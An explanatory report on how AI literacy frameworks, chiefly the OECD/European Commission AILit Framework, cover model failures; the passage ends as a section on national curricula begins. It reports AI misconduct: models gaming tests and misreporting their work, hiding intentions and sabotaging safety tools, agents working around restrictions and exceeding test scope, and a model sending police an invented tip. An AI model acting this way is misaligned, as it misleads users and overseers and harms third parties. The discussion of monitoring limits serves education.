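# How public AI literacy programmes teach model unreliability, deception and control

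## What AI literacy programmes are and which failures they could teach

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes that a person needs to understand, judge and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or to decide not to use them. This definition closely follows the wording of *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a framework for schools that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote with the European Commission. By this definition, someone who writes excellent prompts but believes every reply is not fully AI literate, because they don't judge what the system tells them.

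School systems teach AI literacy through their curricula, the documents that require or recommend what pupils learn, at which age and in which subject. International bodies publish frameworks, which list what learners should know and be able to do but prescribe no lessons. KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) notes that the OECD's 2029 PISA study will also assess media and AI literacy for the first time. Governments also train adults, mostly for work. Nearly a quarter of European workers already use AI for work tasks, according to a European Commission figure cited by interface, a technology policy think tank. AI companies publish courses for users of their products, so they have to explain the faults of something they sell.

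All this teaching can give learners a better mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves that they use to predict when it will fail. The practical aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting AI answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. People miss that aim through over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) or under-reliance (rejecting right ones). A course that frightens pupils out of trusting any answer just replaces over-reliance with under-reliance.

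Programmes also cover privacy, copyright, bias and the misuse of AI, such as forging videos. The failures described here can occur without misuse, when a user asks an ordinary question, and most of them result from how developers build the systems.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models. Training runs in roughly three steps:

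1. **Text prediction.** Developers collect an enormous body of text. The program receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the word that really came next would have had a higher probability. After a vast number of repetitions the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly.
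2. **Feedback.** People rate or compare the model's answers. Developers usually fit a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model towards answers with higher predicted ratings. The usual name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
3. **Reward for results.** The model attempts tasks that a computer can score, such as a sum with a known answer or a piece of software that must pass a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Many of these tasks now involve agents, which are models that take a long series of actions: opening web pages, running code, filling in forms.

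Truth is not a separate item in this list. It has an influence only to the extent that the text, the raters and the tests happen to reflect it, and each failure starts where they do not.

### Invented facts

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

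Text prediction explains much of this. Sentences that give a birthday are common and look alike, so a model easily learns their form, but the dates follow no pattern. If a particular person's birthday hardly ever appeared in the training text, the model has learned the form of the answer without the date, and the most plausible continuation is still a date.

Kalai and colleagues turn the intuition into a bound. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

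error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that look plausible, and δ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after the first step of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that would misclassify 10% of such statements will get about 20% or more wrong when it writes them itself. A related result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

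The mathematics assumes error-free training text, so mistakes on the internet cannot fully explain model errors. It also doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time. However, it concerns base models and gives no error rate for a finished product that can search the web.

Later training should remove the problem and often reduces it, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists because of how models are scored. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores tunes it to guess. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's co-authors, proposes deducting points for errors. With a one-point penalty, the same guess earns an average of 0.3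 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so "I don't know" becomes the better answer.

Human feedback can have the same effect as the scoring. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

Researchers appear to disagree about whether hallucination will ever go away. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable people find these models, recounts a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI, where Kalai works, holds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Much of the conflict disappears if "I don't know" does not count as a failure, since a model that must answer everything will sometimes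 be wrong but could avoid those errors by declining to answer. Current models do not reliably decline when they should. The later version of Kalai's paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), still describes hallucination as present in state-of-the-art systems.

### Flattery, and other things that training rewards by mistake

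Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It comes mainly from training on human feedback, which teaches the model to produce the responses that raters prefer. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence from Sharma and colleagues that raters prefer responses that agree with them.

An example with invented numbers shows how training can make a model more agreeable. Suppose users state a mistaken opinion and ask what the model thinks. At the start of training, the model corrects half of them and agrees with the other half. Raters approve 60% of the honest answers and 75% of the agreeable ones, so the average approval is 67.5%. Training typically compares each answer with the average, which puts honest answers 7.5 points below it and agreeable answers 7.5 points above. This makes agreeable answers a little more frequent.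 When they reach 80% of the total, the average is 72% and honest answers are 12 points below it. Honest answers stay below the average throughout, so training keeps making them less frequent.

In practice, developers restrain the process by penalising drift from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the ratio of agreeable to honest answers settles at e^(0.15/β) to 1. When β is 0.15, 73% of answers are agreeable, and when the penalty is weaker, with β at 0.05, 95% are. A 15-point gap in approval can therefore produce a much larger gap in behaviour. Meanwhile, user approval rises from 67.5% towards 75%, so the developer's chart appears to show progress.

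The same procedure would produce a more honest model if the raters looked up the facts first and approved 75% of the honest answers and 60% of the agreeable ones. The fault lies in the target, because the developers wanted good advice but measured approval. Sycophancy is therefore a specification failure, in which a system does what its training or instructions rewarded rather than what people wanted. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists sycophancy in a 2025 risk report next to "test-hardcoding", where a model writes software that produces the particular answers a test looks for without solving the actual problem. Both failures raise the measured score without improving what people cared about.

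A specification can also fail because someone forgot to include an instruction. A list of prohibitions covers only what its author thought of. Adults know this difficulty from giving instructions to a contractor or a teenager.

### Deception by a model

A model deceives when its output or action creates a false belief in a way that serves the goal it is pursuing. When a fraudster uses AI to clone a voice, the deceiver is the fraudster, not the model. A learner can accept this definition without deciding whether machines have awareness, feelings or malice.

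The third step of training can teach a model to mislead. Suppose a model is rewarded on a coding task when the tests pass, and it finds a way to pass them without solving the problem. The grader may mark it down if its final report mentions the shortcut, but it keeps the reward if it reports the job as done. As long as graders cannot tell the difference, training reinforces both the shortcut and the misleading report, for the same reason that it favoured agreeable answers.

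IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* summarises a paper that Anthropic published in November 2025 about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. In separate case studies, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program's code or mislabelled a transcript.

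These findings show that the behaviour exists. They don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the coding model was experimental and Anthropic offers its case studies as reference points for building tests and safeguards. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on an older set of tests in which models had resorted to blackmail. The sensible position for a teacher is somewhere between "chatbots lie to you" and "a machine cannot deceive".

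### How systems fail in late 2026

In 2023, a teacher could easily show a chatbot failing by asking it a simple question and getting a silly answer. This is now much harder to do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

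The researchers, who work at Google, then measured consistency. Their questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and they estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen right answers in total. The five best models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small error rates add up quickly when people give a model a long task in which every step has to be right.

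The pattern of errors is more instructive than these totals, which don't estimate error rates in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if a model in their trial panel had failed it at least once, and they gave the models no search or other tools. People also made mistakes, and 91% of their individual answers to the original question in each family were correct.

About 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models were errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position or direction or a miscount. (An AI model labelled the errors, and labelling by a second model from another company gave 72%.) Longer reasoning helped a lot with text and symbols but very little with pictures. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Learners will naturally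 guess whether a machine can do a task by asking whether they could do it themselves. In this test, that guess would have misled them, because human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across task categories (−0.64).

The usual classroom advice to ask the model again catches only some mistakes, since about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. The usual advice to look for signs of doubt is also unreliable. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or responded to a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.

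All of this concerns single answers to single questions, but agents can also fail through the actions they take. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes things Claude did on real websites and servers during tests and internal work. The actions fell into four categories: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data protected by a token or a fee, and getting round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

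One case shows several failures at once. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which mentions a person "matching the description", but the website contained no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The tip's content was a hallucination, and the gap in the instructions was a specification failure. Sending the tip also meets the definition of deception because it would have misled a detective in the course of completing a task, although there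 was no sign that the model was scheming. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

Most of the actions in the October account followed a simpler pattern, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Rewarding a model for results would be expected to encourage this behaviour, although it is an inference that it did so in these cases. Other companies have similar trouble. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to the same article.

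More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public models were off. The rate of about one run in five therefore applies to a model asked to attack something without those safeguards. Anthropic writes that in some earlier incidents in security tests, the models never left the exercise they were attempting, never tried to conceal evidence, and would be unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.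 This is a developer's judgement of its own product, but it fits the idea that a system can pursue the wrong goal openly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributes the incidents to poor operational security, together with motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

### Why people cannot catch everything

Oversight is people's ability to notice, correct or stop what an AI system does. Much public advice about AI is to exercise oversight by checking the output and keeping a human in charge. This advice is sound but has limits, which matter more as the systems improve.

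Rare errors are easy to miss and forget. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are scattered at random, someone who carefully checks twenty of its answers has a 67% chance of finding no mistakes. Users who find none will conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time, and will encounter a mistake later. Psychologists call the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a diligent, reasonable person might develop it after a long run of correct answers.

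Volume is another obstacle. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a batch of transcripts in which staff later found a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for a closer look. Reading those at one minute each would take one person about 85 working years, so Claude read them. The wider search found no further case as severe. The example is fairly typical of oversight at this scale, in which people set up the search, a machine carries it out, and the result depends on the machine and on where people chose to look.

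An agent can fill in a form and send it in seconds, so a human who reads the log afterwards is too late to stop it. Philadelphia's police learned of the July tip only in October, when Anthropic told them, and they criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Restricting in advance what an agent can do is a different kind of control from monitoring it, and for fast systems it is often the only kind that takes effect in time.

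### What an accurately informed learner would accept

Someone with an accurate picture of AI systems in December 2026 would agree with the following eight statements.

1. A model can produce a false statement in the same fluent, confident style as a true one, so style is poor evidence of truth.
2. The best models answer most everyday questions correctly. Their errors are uncommon and irregular, and a long run of right answers does not guarantee the next one.
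3. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for a model, and the reverse. Reading and counting things in pictures is a particular weakness.
4. Models invent facts partly because training and testing have rewarded guessing. Cleaner data alone would not stop it, while rewarding "I don't know" would help.
5. Models lean towards agreeing with the user, so a model's agreement is weak confirmation of one's own opinion.
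6. A system does what its training and instructions reward, which can differ from what people meant. An agent that meets an obstacle may work around it when it should stop.
7. A model's output or actions can mislead people in ways that serve its task, including about its own work. Developers have documented this mainly in tests, and it implies nothing about feelings or malice.
8. Human checking catches some failures and misses others. It works best when people direct it at the answers and actions where a mistake would cost most, and when they limit beforehand what an agent is able to do.

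Teaching materials can cover each failure to one of four depths. A failure is *absent* if the programme does not mention it, *named* if the programme mentions it without giving a cause, *explained* if the programme says why it happens, and *practised* if learners work on it in a task. For example, a programme names sycophancy if it warns that "chatbots may tell you what you want to hear", and explains it if it describes how training on human ratings can reward answers that people approve of. Learners might practise by putting the same question to a chatbot twice, once with a wrong opinion attached, and comparing the replies. The levels describe coverage, not accuracy. A lesson that attributes hallucination entirely to errors in the training data counts as explaining it, even though Kalai and colleagues derived their bound for error-free data.

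## What the international frameworks say

The OECD and the European Commission published the final version of *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (the AILit Framework) on 18 June 2026. It covers primary and secondary school. The framework is not binding, and school systems are expected to adapt it.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its *AI Competency Framework for Students* in 2024. It sets out twelve competences across four areas (a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design) and three levels (understand, apply and create). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, issued Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)12, which is addressed to governments and is not binding.

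The German edition of the AILit Framework, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), says UNESCO influenced the framework's aim of being usable worldwide and its clear distinction between what learners should achieve and how teachers help them achieve it. The coverage levels below apply only to the AILit Framework, which pairs every competence with classroom exercises and will feed into the PISA 2029 study.

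### The structure of the AILit Framework

The framework has 19 competences, which are things a learner should be able to do. They fall into four domains, with seven competences in Engage with AI and four each in Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. "Engage 3" means the third competence in the Engage domain. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, each with a short classroom scenario, for 57 scenarios in all.

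The competences draw on 17 numbered knowledge statements, seven skills and six attitudes. Each competence lists the knowledge statements it uses, so a teacher preparing a lesson on Engage 3 will probably look up its two statements and may never read the other 15.

The OECD's PDF of the AILit Framework appears to contain copying errors in the links between competences and statements. Create 1 has the same list of statements as Engage 7, and Create 4 has the same list as Create 2. The interactive edition gives different lists that fit better. Neither version links any competence to statement 3.4, which is about systems that people cannot explain.

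| Failure | Coverage | Main passages | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Practised | Statement 3.2; Engage 3 at all levels | Why models invent facts |
| Flattery | Practised, in one advanced scenario | Engage 1 | Flattery as a by-product of training, and its cost in accuracy |
| Pursuing the wrong goal | Absent | Nearest: statement 2.4; Shape 2 | The gap between what training rewards and what people want |
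| Deception by a model | Absent | Nearest: statement 3.2, on manipulation | Misleading output that serves the model's task |
| Limits of oversight | Named | Statement 3.4; remarks on excessive trust | Missed errors, volume and speed |

The table records what a teacher would find in the text. Document analysis cannot show whether anyone teaches it, how textbook publishers fill the gaps or what pupils remember a year later. Even a teacher who follows the text closely will leave things out, since the OECD and European Union concede that covering every aspect in equal detail is not always realistic and encourage teachers to set their own priorities. The three levels do not correspond to ages or school years, so many pupils may never learn about a failure that appears only at the advanced level. But a well-informed teacher can add a missing failure to an existing exercise in five minutes, and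 several of the exercises lend themselves to this.

### Invented facts: good exercises, little explanation

In the Engage 3 competence, learners evaluate whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. Accepting a sound answer counts as a success, which is sensible because teaching pupils only to find faults would push them towards under-reliance.

At the basic level, pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem, and its explanation, with the method their teacher taught. This makes them read the working as well as the answer. However, a correct solution may use another method, and a pupil could easily mistake the difference for an error.

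The intermediate exercise is the best known part of the material on hallucination, and probably the most useful. Small groups plan an itinerary for a tourist visiting their home town. The teacher hands out AI-generated restaurant recommendations, and the pupils use other sources to decide whether each one is outdated, inaccurate or a "hallucination". They then judge from their own experience whether a visitor would like the place. Pupils know the town and can check the facts quickly. They also have to distinguish a restaurant that closed last year from one that never existed, a distinction that most warnings about AI errors omit.

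However, the exercise depends on the list containing some errors. If each recommendation has an independent 98% chance of being right, a list of ten contains no mistakes 82% of the time, so most groups would find nothing to correct. The teacher supplies the list and can choose one with known mistakes. The instructions don't mention this, though there was little need to in 2023, when errors were more common.

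At the advanced level, the teacher presents several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event. Learners check them against primary or secondary sources and argue for the one they would include in a final report. This is harder than checking an address, because an interpretation can mislead by leaving things out even when every fact in it is true.

The framework covers practice more fully than it explains why models invent facts. Engage 3 draws on statements 3.1 and 3.2. Under statement 3.2, the sophistication of generated content makes fact and fabrication hard to tell apart, which raises the risk of misinformation, hallucination and manipulation. This explains why people believe an invented fact, but not why the model invented it. The glossary defines hallucination as plausible information that AI algorithms make up, and it doesn't give a cause either.

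Statements 1.1 and 1.3 begin to explain why models invent facts. They describe systems that generate outputs from probabilities, and a teacher could use this to explain the invented birthday in the previous section. Engage 3 lists neither statement, but Engage 2 lists 1.3. At the intermediate level of Engage 2, pupils pick a common myth, such as "AI is always correct", and make a poster, video or podcast that corrects it by explaining how AI works. A class that did the exercises for both Engage 2 and Engage 3 could connect the two. The framework does not mention the other half of the cause, that developers' tests have rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance.

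Statement 3.3, that a system may give different outputs for the same input, is in a similar position. It is useful to anyone checking an answer, because asking again exposes some errors, though not the ones a model repeats every time. But only Create 3 lists it, and that competence is about getting good feedback from a chatbot.

The advanced scenario of Engage 7 uses the word "hallucinations" in a way that could confuse pupils. They consider an AI system that finds patterns in climate data and makes predictions, and they weigh clearer forecasts against the risk of hallucinations. A forecasting system that gets next summer's rainfall wrong has made an ordinary prediction error. If every wrong output counts as a hallucination, pupils can't use the word to distinguish an invented source from an uncertain estimate.

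### Flattery as a sales technique

Flattery appears once in the classroom scenarios. At the advanced level of Engage 1, learners look at screenshots from chatbots and apps and try to identify when the design is meant to persuade rather than inform. With a teacher, they discuss how "streak" counts (tallies of consecutive days of use), character names or "overly-agreeable responses might be engineered to increase engagement".

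This deserves some credit because it gives learners a sign to look for and a reason for it, and has them practise on realistic material. It also introduces the failure through a familiar experience, since many teenagers have kept up a streak in an app and can say how it felt.

The reason it offers is only partly right. Companies do design products to hold attention, and a company may tolerate an agreeable model because users return to it. But training on human ratings also produces flattery without anyone designing it. A pupil who has learned that flattery is a sales technique will expect it from a companion app with a cartoon character and a streak counter. The same pupil may not expect it from a plain homework assistant paid for by the school, although training on human ratings would lead to flattery in both.

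The exercise also treats agreeableness as a problem of attention and time spent, but doesn't address its effect on accuracy. Engage 1 lists only statement 1.4, on the variety of AI systems, and no knowledge statement covers flattery.

The omission is most noticeable in Create 3, where learners use AI to get feedback on their own work. At the basic level, they compare two prompts and decide which produced more accurate or useful feedback. At the advanced level, they compare an early draft of an essay with a version revised after AI feedback, mark which changes came from the tool, and explain which suggestions they took. Flattery does most harm when a pupil asks a chatbot whether their essay is any good, but none of the three scenarios mentions that the praise might be unearned. The basic exercise could teach this if one prompt presented an idea as the pupil's own and the other presented the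 same idea as a stranger's, so that the class could see whether the verdict changes.

### Rewards without wrong goals

The first part of Statement 2.4 describes systems trained to find patterns in data that people have selected, categorised and prioritised. The second part adds that training can involve reinforcement learning, in which systems "improve performance through trial-and-error interactions" guided by feedback and rewards. This is a brief account of the third training step described in the previous section, and its inclusion in a school framework is welcome.

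Statement 2.4 does not mention that a system can earn a reward without doing what was intended. "Improve performance" suggests that a higher reward means a better system, but in test-hardcoding a model earns the reward without solving the problem. Only Shape 3 lists the statement, and pupils do not reward anything in its scenarios, which are all about data: which examples to collect for a recycling sorter, how to group animals, and how a class vote compares with a survey of the whole school.

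The complete final text, including the introduction, glossary and annexes, contains no statement that an AI system may pursue a goal other than the one people intended. (The German edition replaces a few classroom examples, so that a vote on a class pet becomes a vote on a class trip, but none of these changes affects the point.) Several passages come close:

- The definition of AI, which the writers take from the EU's AI Act, refers to systems that work towards explicit or implicit objectives. An implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down, so this would be a natural place to mention that it may not be the right one. The text doesn't return to it.
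- A box in the introduction describes systems that generate outputs likely to reach a goal or earn a reward, without awareness, understanding or intention. The purpose of the box is to stop young people mistaking AI for a person.
- The description of the "adaptable" attitude mentions unpredictable behaviour by AI systems. The learner's response there is to reformulate the problem and try another approach.
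- The description of the "empathetic" attitude mentions unintended results, meaning results that differ between groups of people.
- The glossary defines an AI agent as an advanced system that plans and carries out complex tasks autonomously on the basis of overarching goals. No classroom scenario has learners supervise one.

Some of the exercises come closer than the statements do. At the basic level of Manage 2, pupils direct a classmate who plays a robot and sorts pictures of rubbish according to their criteria. Then they watch what the "robot" does with new pictures that fit none of the criteria. Their instructions have the same kind of gap as the one behind the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The scenario uses this gap as a reason to try learning from data. Before moving on to that, a teacher could ask whether the robot did anything wrong.

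Shape 2 comes closest to teaching specification failure. Learners examine a system that recommends new music, define in small groups what would make it successful, and compare its recommendations for users with different tastes. They learn that somebody has to choose what counts as success. The activity would teach specification failure directly if learners also asked what a system would do if it were rewarded only for meeting that criterion.

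Suppose a group judges the recommender by how many of its songs people play to the end. One system suggests ten songs that closely resemble old favourites, and the listener finishes nine. Another suggests ten unfamiliar songs, and the listener finishes six and comes to love three. The first system scores higher, nine to six, although the group set out to judge a system for recommending *new* music. Twelve-year-olds could work out with pencil and paper that training on this criterion would make the recommendations steadily more familiar while the score rose.

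At the advanced level of Shape 1, learners analyse a navigation app that shortens some people's journeys while sending congestion and noise into certain neighbourhoods. The framework treats this as a question of who benefits and who is harmed. It is also an example of a narrow objective, because the app does well on its own measure but badly on something the measure leaves out. Learners could apply the same idea to a chatbot or a software agent, even where no neighbourhood is affected.

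The treatment of bias shows that the writers consider causes teachable. Statement 2.5 traces bias to training data and algorithm design, and notes that people can accidentally increase it. In Engage 6, learners explore how and why facial recognition performs differently across groups, so they already study one system that does what it learned in training and still fails people. Extending the lesson from data to rewards would take one added sentence in statement 2.4 and one more scenario.

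### Manipulation by whom?

The text also contains no statement that an AI system may itself deceive. Statement 3.2 lists "manipulation" alongside misinformation, hallucination and misrepresentation, but does not specify who is manipulating whom. In the section on critical thinking, the OECD and European Union warn that generated content can seem convincing but be wrong, distorted or manipulative. In the section on self-awareness, they ask learners to analyse how AI can contribute to manipulating users.

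Elsewhere the framework does name the actor, which is always a person or an organisation. The glossary ties disinformation to economic gain or the deliberate deception of the public. At the advanced level of Engage 6, learners analyse how individuals, companies or institutions may build and use AI systems to serve particular interests. These are real and important concerns, but they are about people using AI to deceive other people.

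A model can mislead users without intending to. Nothing in the framework contradicts this, but no statement prepares a learner for it. A reader who combines the passages above with the repeated assurance that AI has no intentions will probably conclude, wrongly, that a model cannot deceive and that any deception must have a human author. This mistake affects practical work, because someone who checks an agent by reading the agent's own summary is relying on the part of its output most likely to conceal a shortcut.

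Shape 1 offers a way to fill the gap. At its basic level, learners read model cards, the documents in which developers describe how a system works, what it is for and what its limits are. Some of the documents that developers publish about their models, such as Anthropic's 2025 risk report, discuss flattery and misleading behaviour quite openly. With a well-chosen extract, a teacher could cover both missing failures within the framework, though some of these documents are harder than "basic" suggests.

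### Oversight, practised but seldom in doubt

The introduction to the Manage domain describes learners who monitor and adjust their use of AI to maintain oversight and keep it in line with human-centred goals. In the Manage 4 exercises, learners first look at how people use AI in sport, journalism and music and consider where a person should play a more active role. At the intermediate level, they watch short videos of self-driving cars, compare the cars' decisions with those a human might make, and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm.

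The discussion covers who should decide and in which situations, but not whether a person could step in at all. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a passenger who needs two seconds to notice a problem and react has travelled about 28 metres before doing anything. Pupils watching a video know that something interesting is coming, can pause it, and have a whole class to help them, whereas the passenger has usually had an hour of faultless driving and may be looking at a phone. A teacher could run the same lesson but ask pupils to raise a hand the moment they would intervene, then count how many were in time.

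The advanced exercise is stronger. Teams use AI-generated messages and images to produce a public awareness campaign on a local issue, such as food waste or safe cycle routes. They set checkpoints before publication, when mistakes are still easy to correct. At each one they compare the output with their goals and their audience's needs, and they change the division of work if content is misleading. In the advanced exercise of Manage 3, teams also decide before they start which steps the AI will do and which they will do themselves. Limits of this kind work even on fast systems, and they are a better part of the framework than the car videos.

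Both exercises assume that someone who looks will see the problem. The glossary omits automation bias, and no scenario has pupils check a long series of outputs in which only one is wrong. The OECD and European Union do warn several times against excessive trust in AI, but mainly because of its effect on learning. They warn that pupils who rely on AI to think for them may do badly in exams where they can't use it, and they cite research on "metacognitive laziness", a decline in people's effort to plan and monitor their own thinking. This harm is different from accepting a wrong answer, and either can happen without the other.

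Statement 3.4 does acknowledge that AI systems differ in transparency, and that while people can sometimes establish how an algorithm has been optimised for particular variables and outcomes, in other cases this is difficult or impossible. This matters because anyone who cannot tell what a system is optimising will struggle to notice that it is optimising the wrong thing. The statement's sources include the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's 2025 edition also discusses loss of control over AI systems, but the framework uses it only for the point about opacity. No competence lists statement 3.4, so a teacher working from the exercises has no particular reason to come across it.

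Statement 4.2 goes beyond the individual user in calling for people to understand, audit and regulate AI systems. Shape 4 lists it, but its scenarios are about improving a system, for example by adding user input to a tool that predicts demand for library books. They don't cover what an auditor does or why a diligent user might need one.

### What the consultation changed

The OECD and the Commission launched the draft online on 22 May 2025, before about 1,000 participants, and collected comments until the end of October. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries responded in some form. Teachers gave 41% of the survey responses, learning designers 15%, policymakers 8% and young people 3%. Eleven education ministries from the European Union also took part. The PISA Governing Board approved the result on 8 April 2026.

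The draft had 22 competences and the final version has 19, though *AILit Framework*, a web page on the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, still gives the number as 22. The final version also omits the draft's section of "learner personas", imagined pupils who showed what AI literacy looks like in action. It does have the three levels and their learner expectations, which respondents had requested more than any other aid to implementation.

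According to the summary in the final text, five themes came up across all groups:

1. Respondents wanted more reflection by learners on their own thinking, including how to recognise manipulation, set boundaries and refuse to use AI.
2. They wanted learners to have more say, through practical experience of designing AI and deciding about it.
3. They found the draft's picture of AI in everyday life too positive and asked for healthy scepticism.
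4. They wanted more on environmental costs.
5. They wanted levels of progression and material they could realistically use.

The OECD's launch announcement describes the response. The final version puts more weight on reflection and self-regulation, and it presents a decision not to use AI as a responsible and informed choice. The scenario about overly agreeable chatbots fits the request for scepticism well, and so does the passage on AI companions in the introduction. The writers also made the message that AI is not human more explicit. (Whether it helps people predict when a system will fail is a separate question.)

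None of the five themes concerns systems that pursue the wrong goal or mislead their users, so the summary gives no sign that the writers considered the subject and rejected it. More likely, few respondents raised it, and the writers mostly kept to what respondents asked for. Most respondents worked in education, and in the summer of 2025 teachers had far more experience of invented references and copied homework than of software agents.

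### Durability, subjects and wellbeing

The annexes list six principles that guided the work: the framework should be foundational, practical, interdisciplinary, durable, global and illustrative.

The framework's competences are meant to stay relevant as AI develops, so they are not tied to particular tools or trends. This is reasonable for a document that schools may use for a decade, and it explains why the framework contains so little about how any specific chatbot behaves.

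They also wanted teachers of every subject to be able to use it. According to the OECD, respondents needed a flexible teaching resource, not an additional subject. The OECD and European Union report that on average only one teacher in three uses AI and that just under 40% had received training on it in 2024. They worry about adding to teachers' workload without giving them time and resources. A geography teacher can already use the tourist itinerary exercise, and some of the exercises need no computer. A lesson on reinforcement learning seems harder to fit into an existing subject, although the robot game and the music recommender suggest that it needn't be.

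The third consideration is pupils' wellbeing. Between the draft and the final version, the writers saw new research on young people turning to AI for emotional support. They cite a survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children and media, in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. This is the main reason they insist that AI is not human and cannot have a real relationship with anyone. The same concern may have made deception an awkward topic, since telling a child that a machine deceives people could make it seem more human. The writers don't give this as a reason, and defining deception without requiring intent would largely avoid the problem.

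Durability is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the result. Statement 3.1, which lists what AI can do and what it lacks, cites works from 2016, 2021, 2022 and 2023. Statement 3.2, on fabrication, cites a single paper from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Lists of abilities and typical mistakes go out of date quickly, and easily spotted hallucinations are already becoming rarer in the best models. Specification failure can get worse as models improve, because better models are better at finding shortcuts. A framework built to last ten years therefore had more reason to include specification failure than the example of the non-existent restaurant.

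## What national and state school curricula require

The OECD and European Commission's framework is not binding on schools, so national and state authorities decide what pupils have to learn. The five school systems compared here differ in how firmly they direct teachers. India includes AI in ordinary schooling from about age eight. England makes one narrow part of the subject compulsory and is consulting on a much larger part. Scotland has an optional guide. In the United States, Utah requires school districts to have an AI policy and trains teachers, while Wyoming relies on a general description of what a school leaver should be able to do.

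The comparison also includes the Five Big Ideas, a set of American guidelines that curriculum writers use in the United States and abroad. The comparison includes no East Asian system, so the pattern may not hold in East Asia.

### What is compulsory, and for how long

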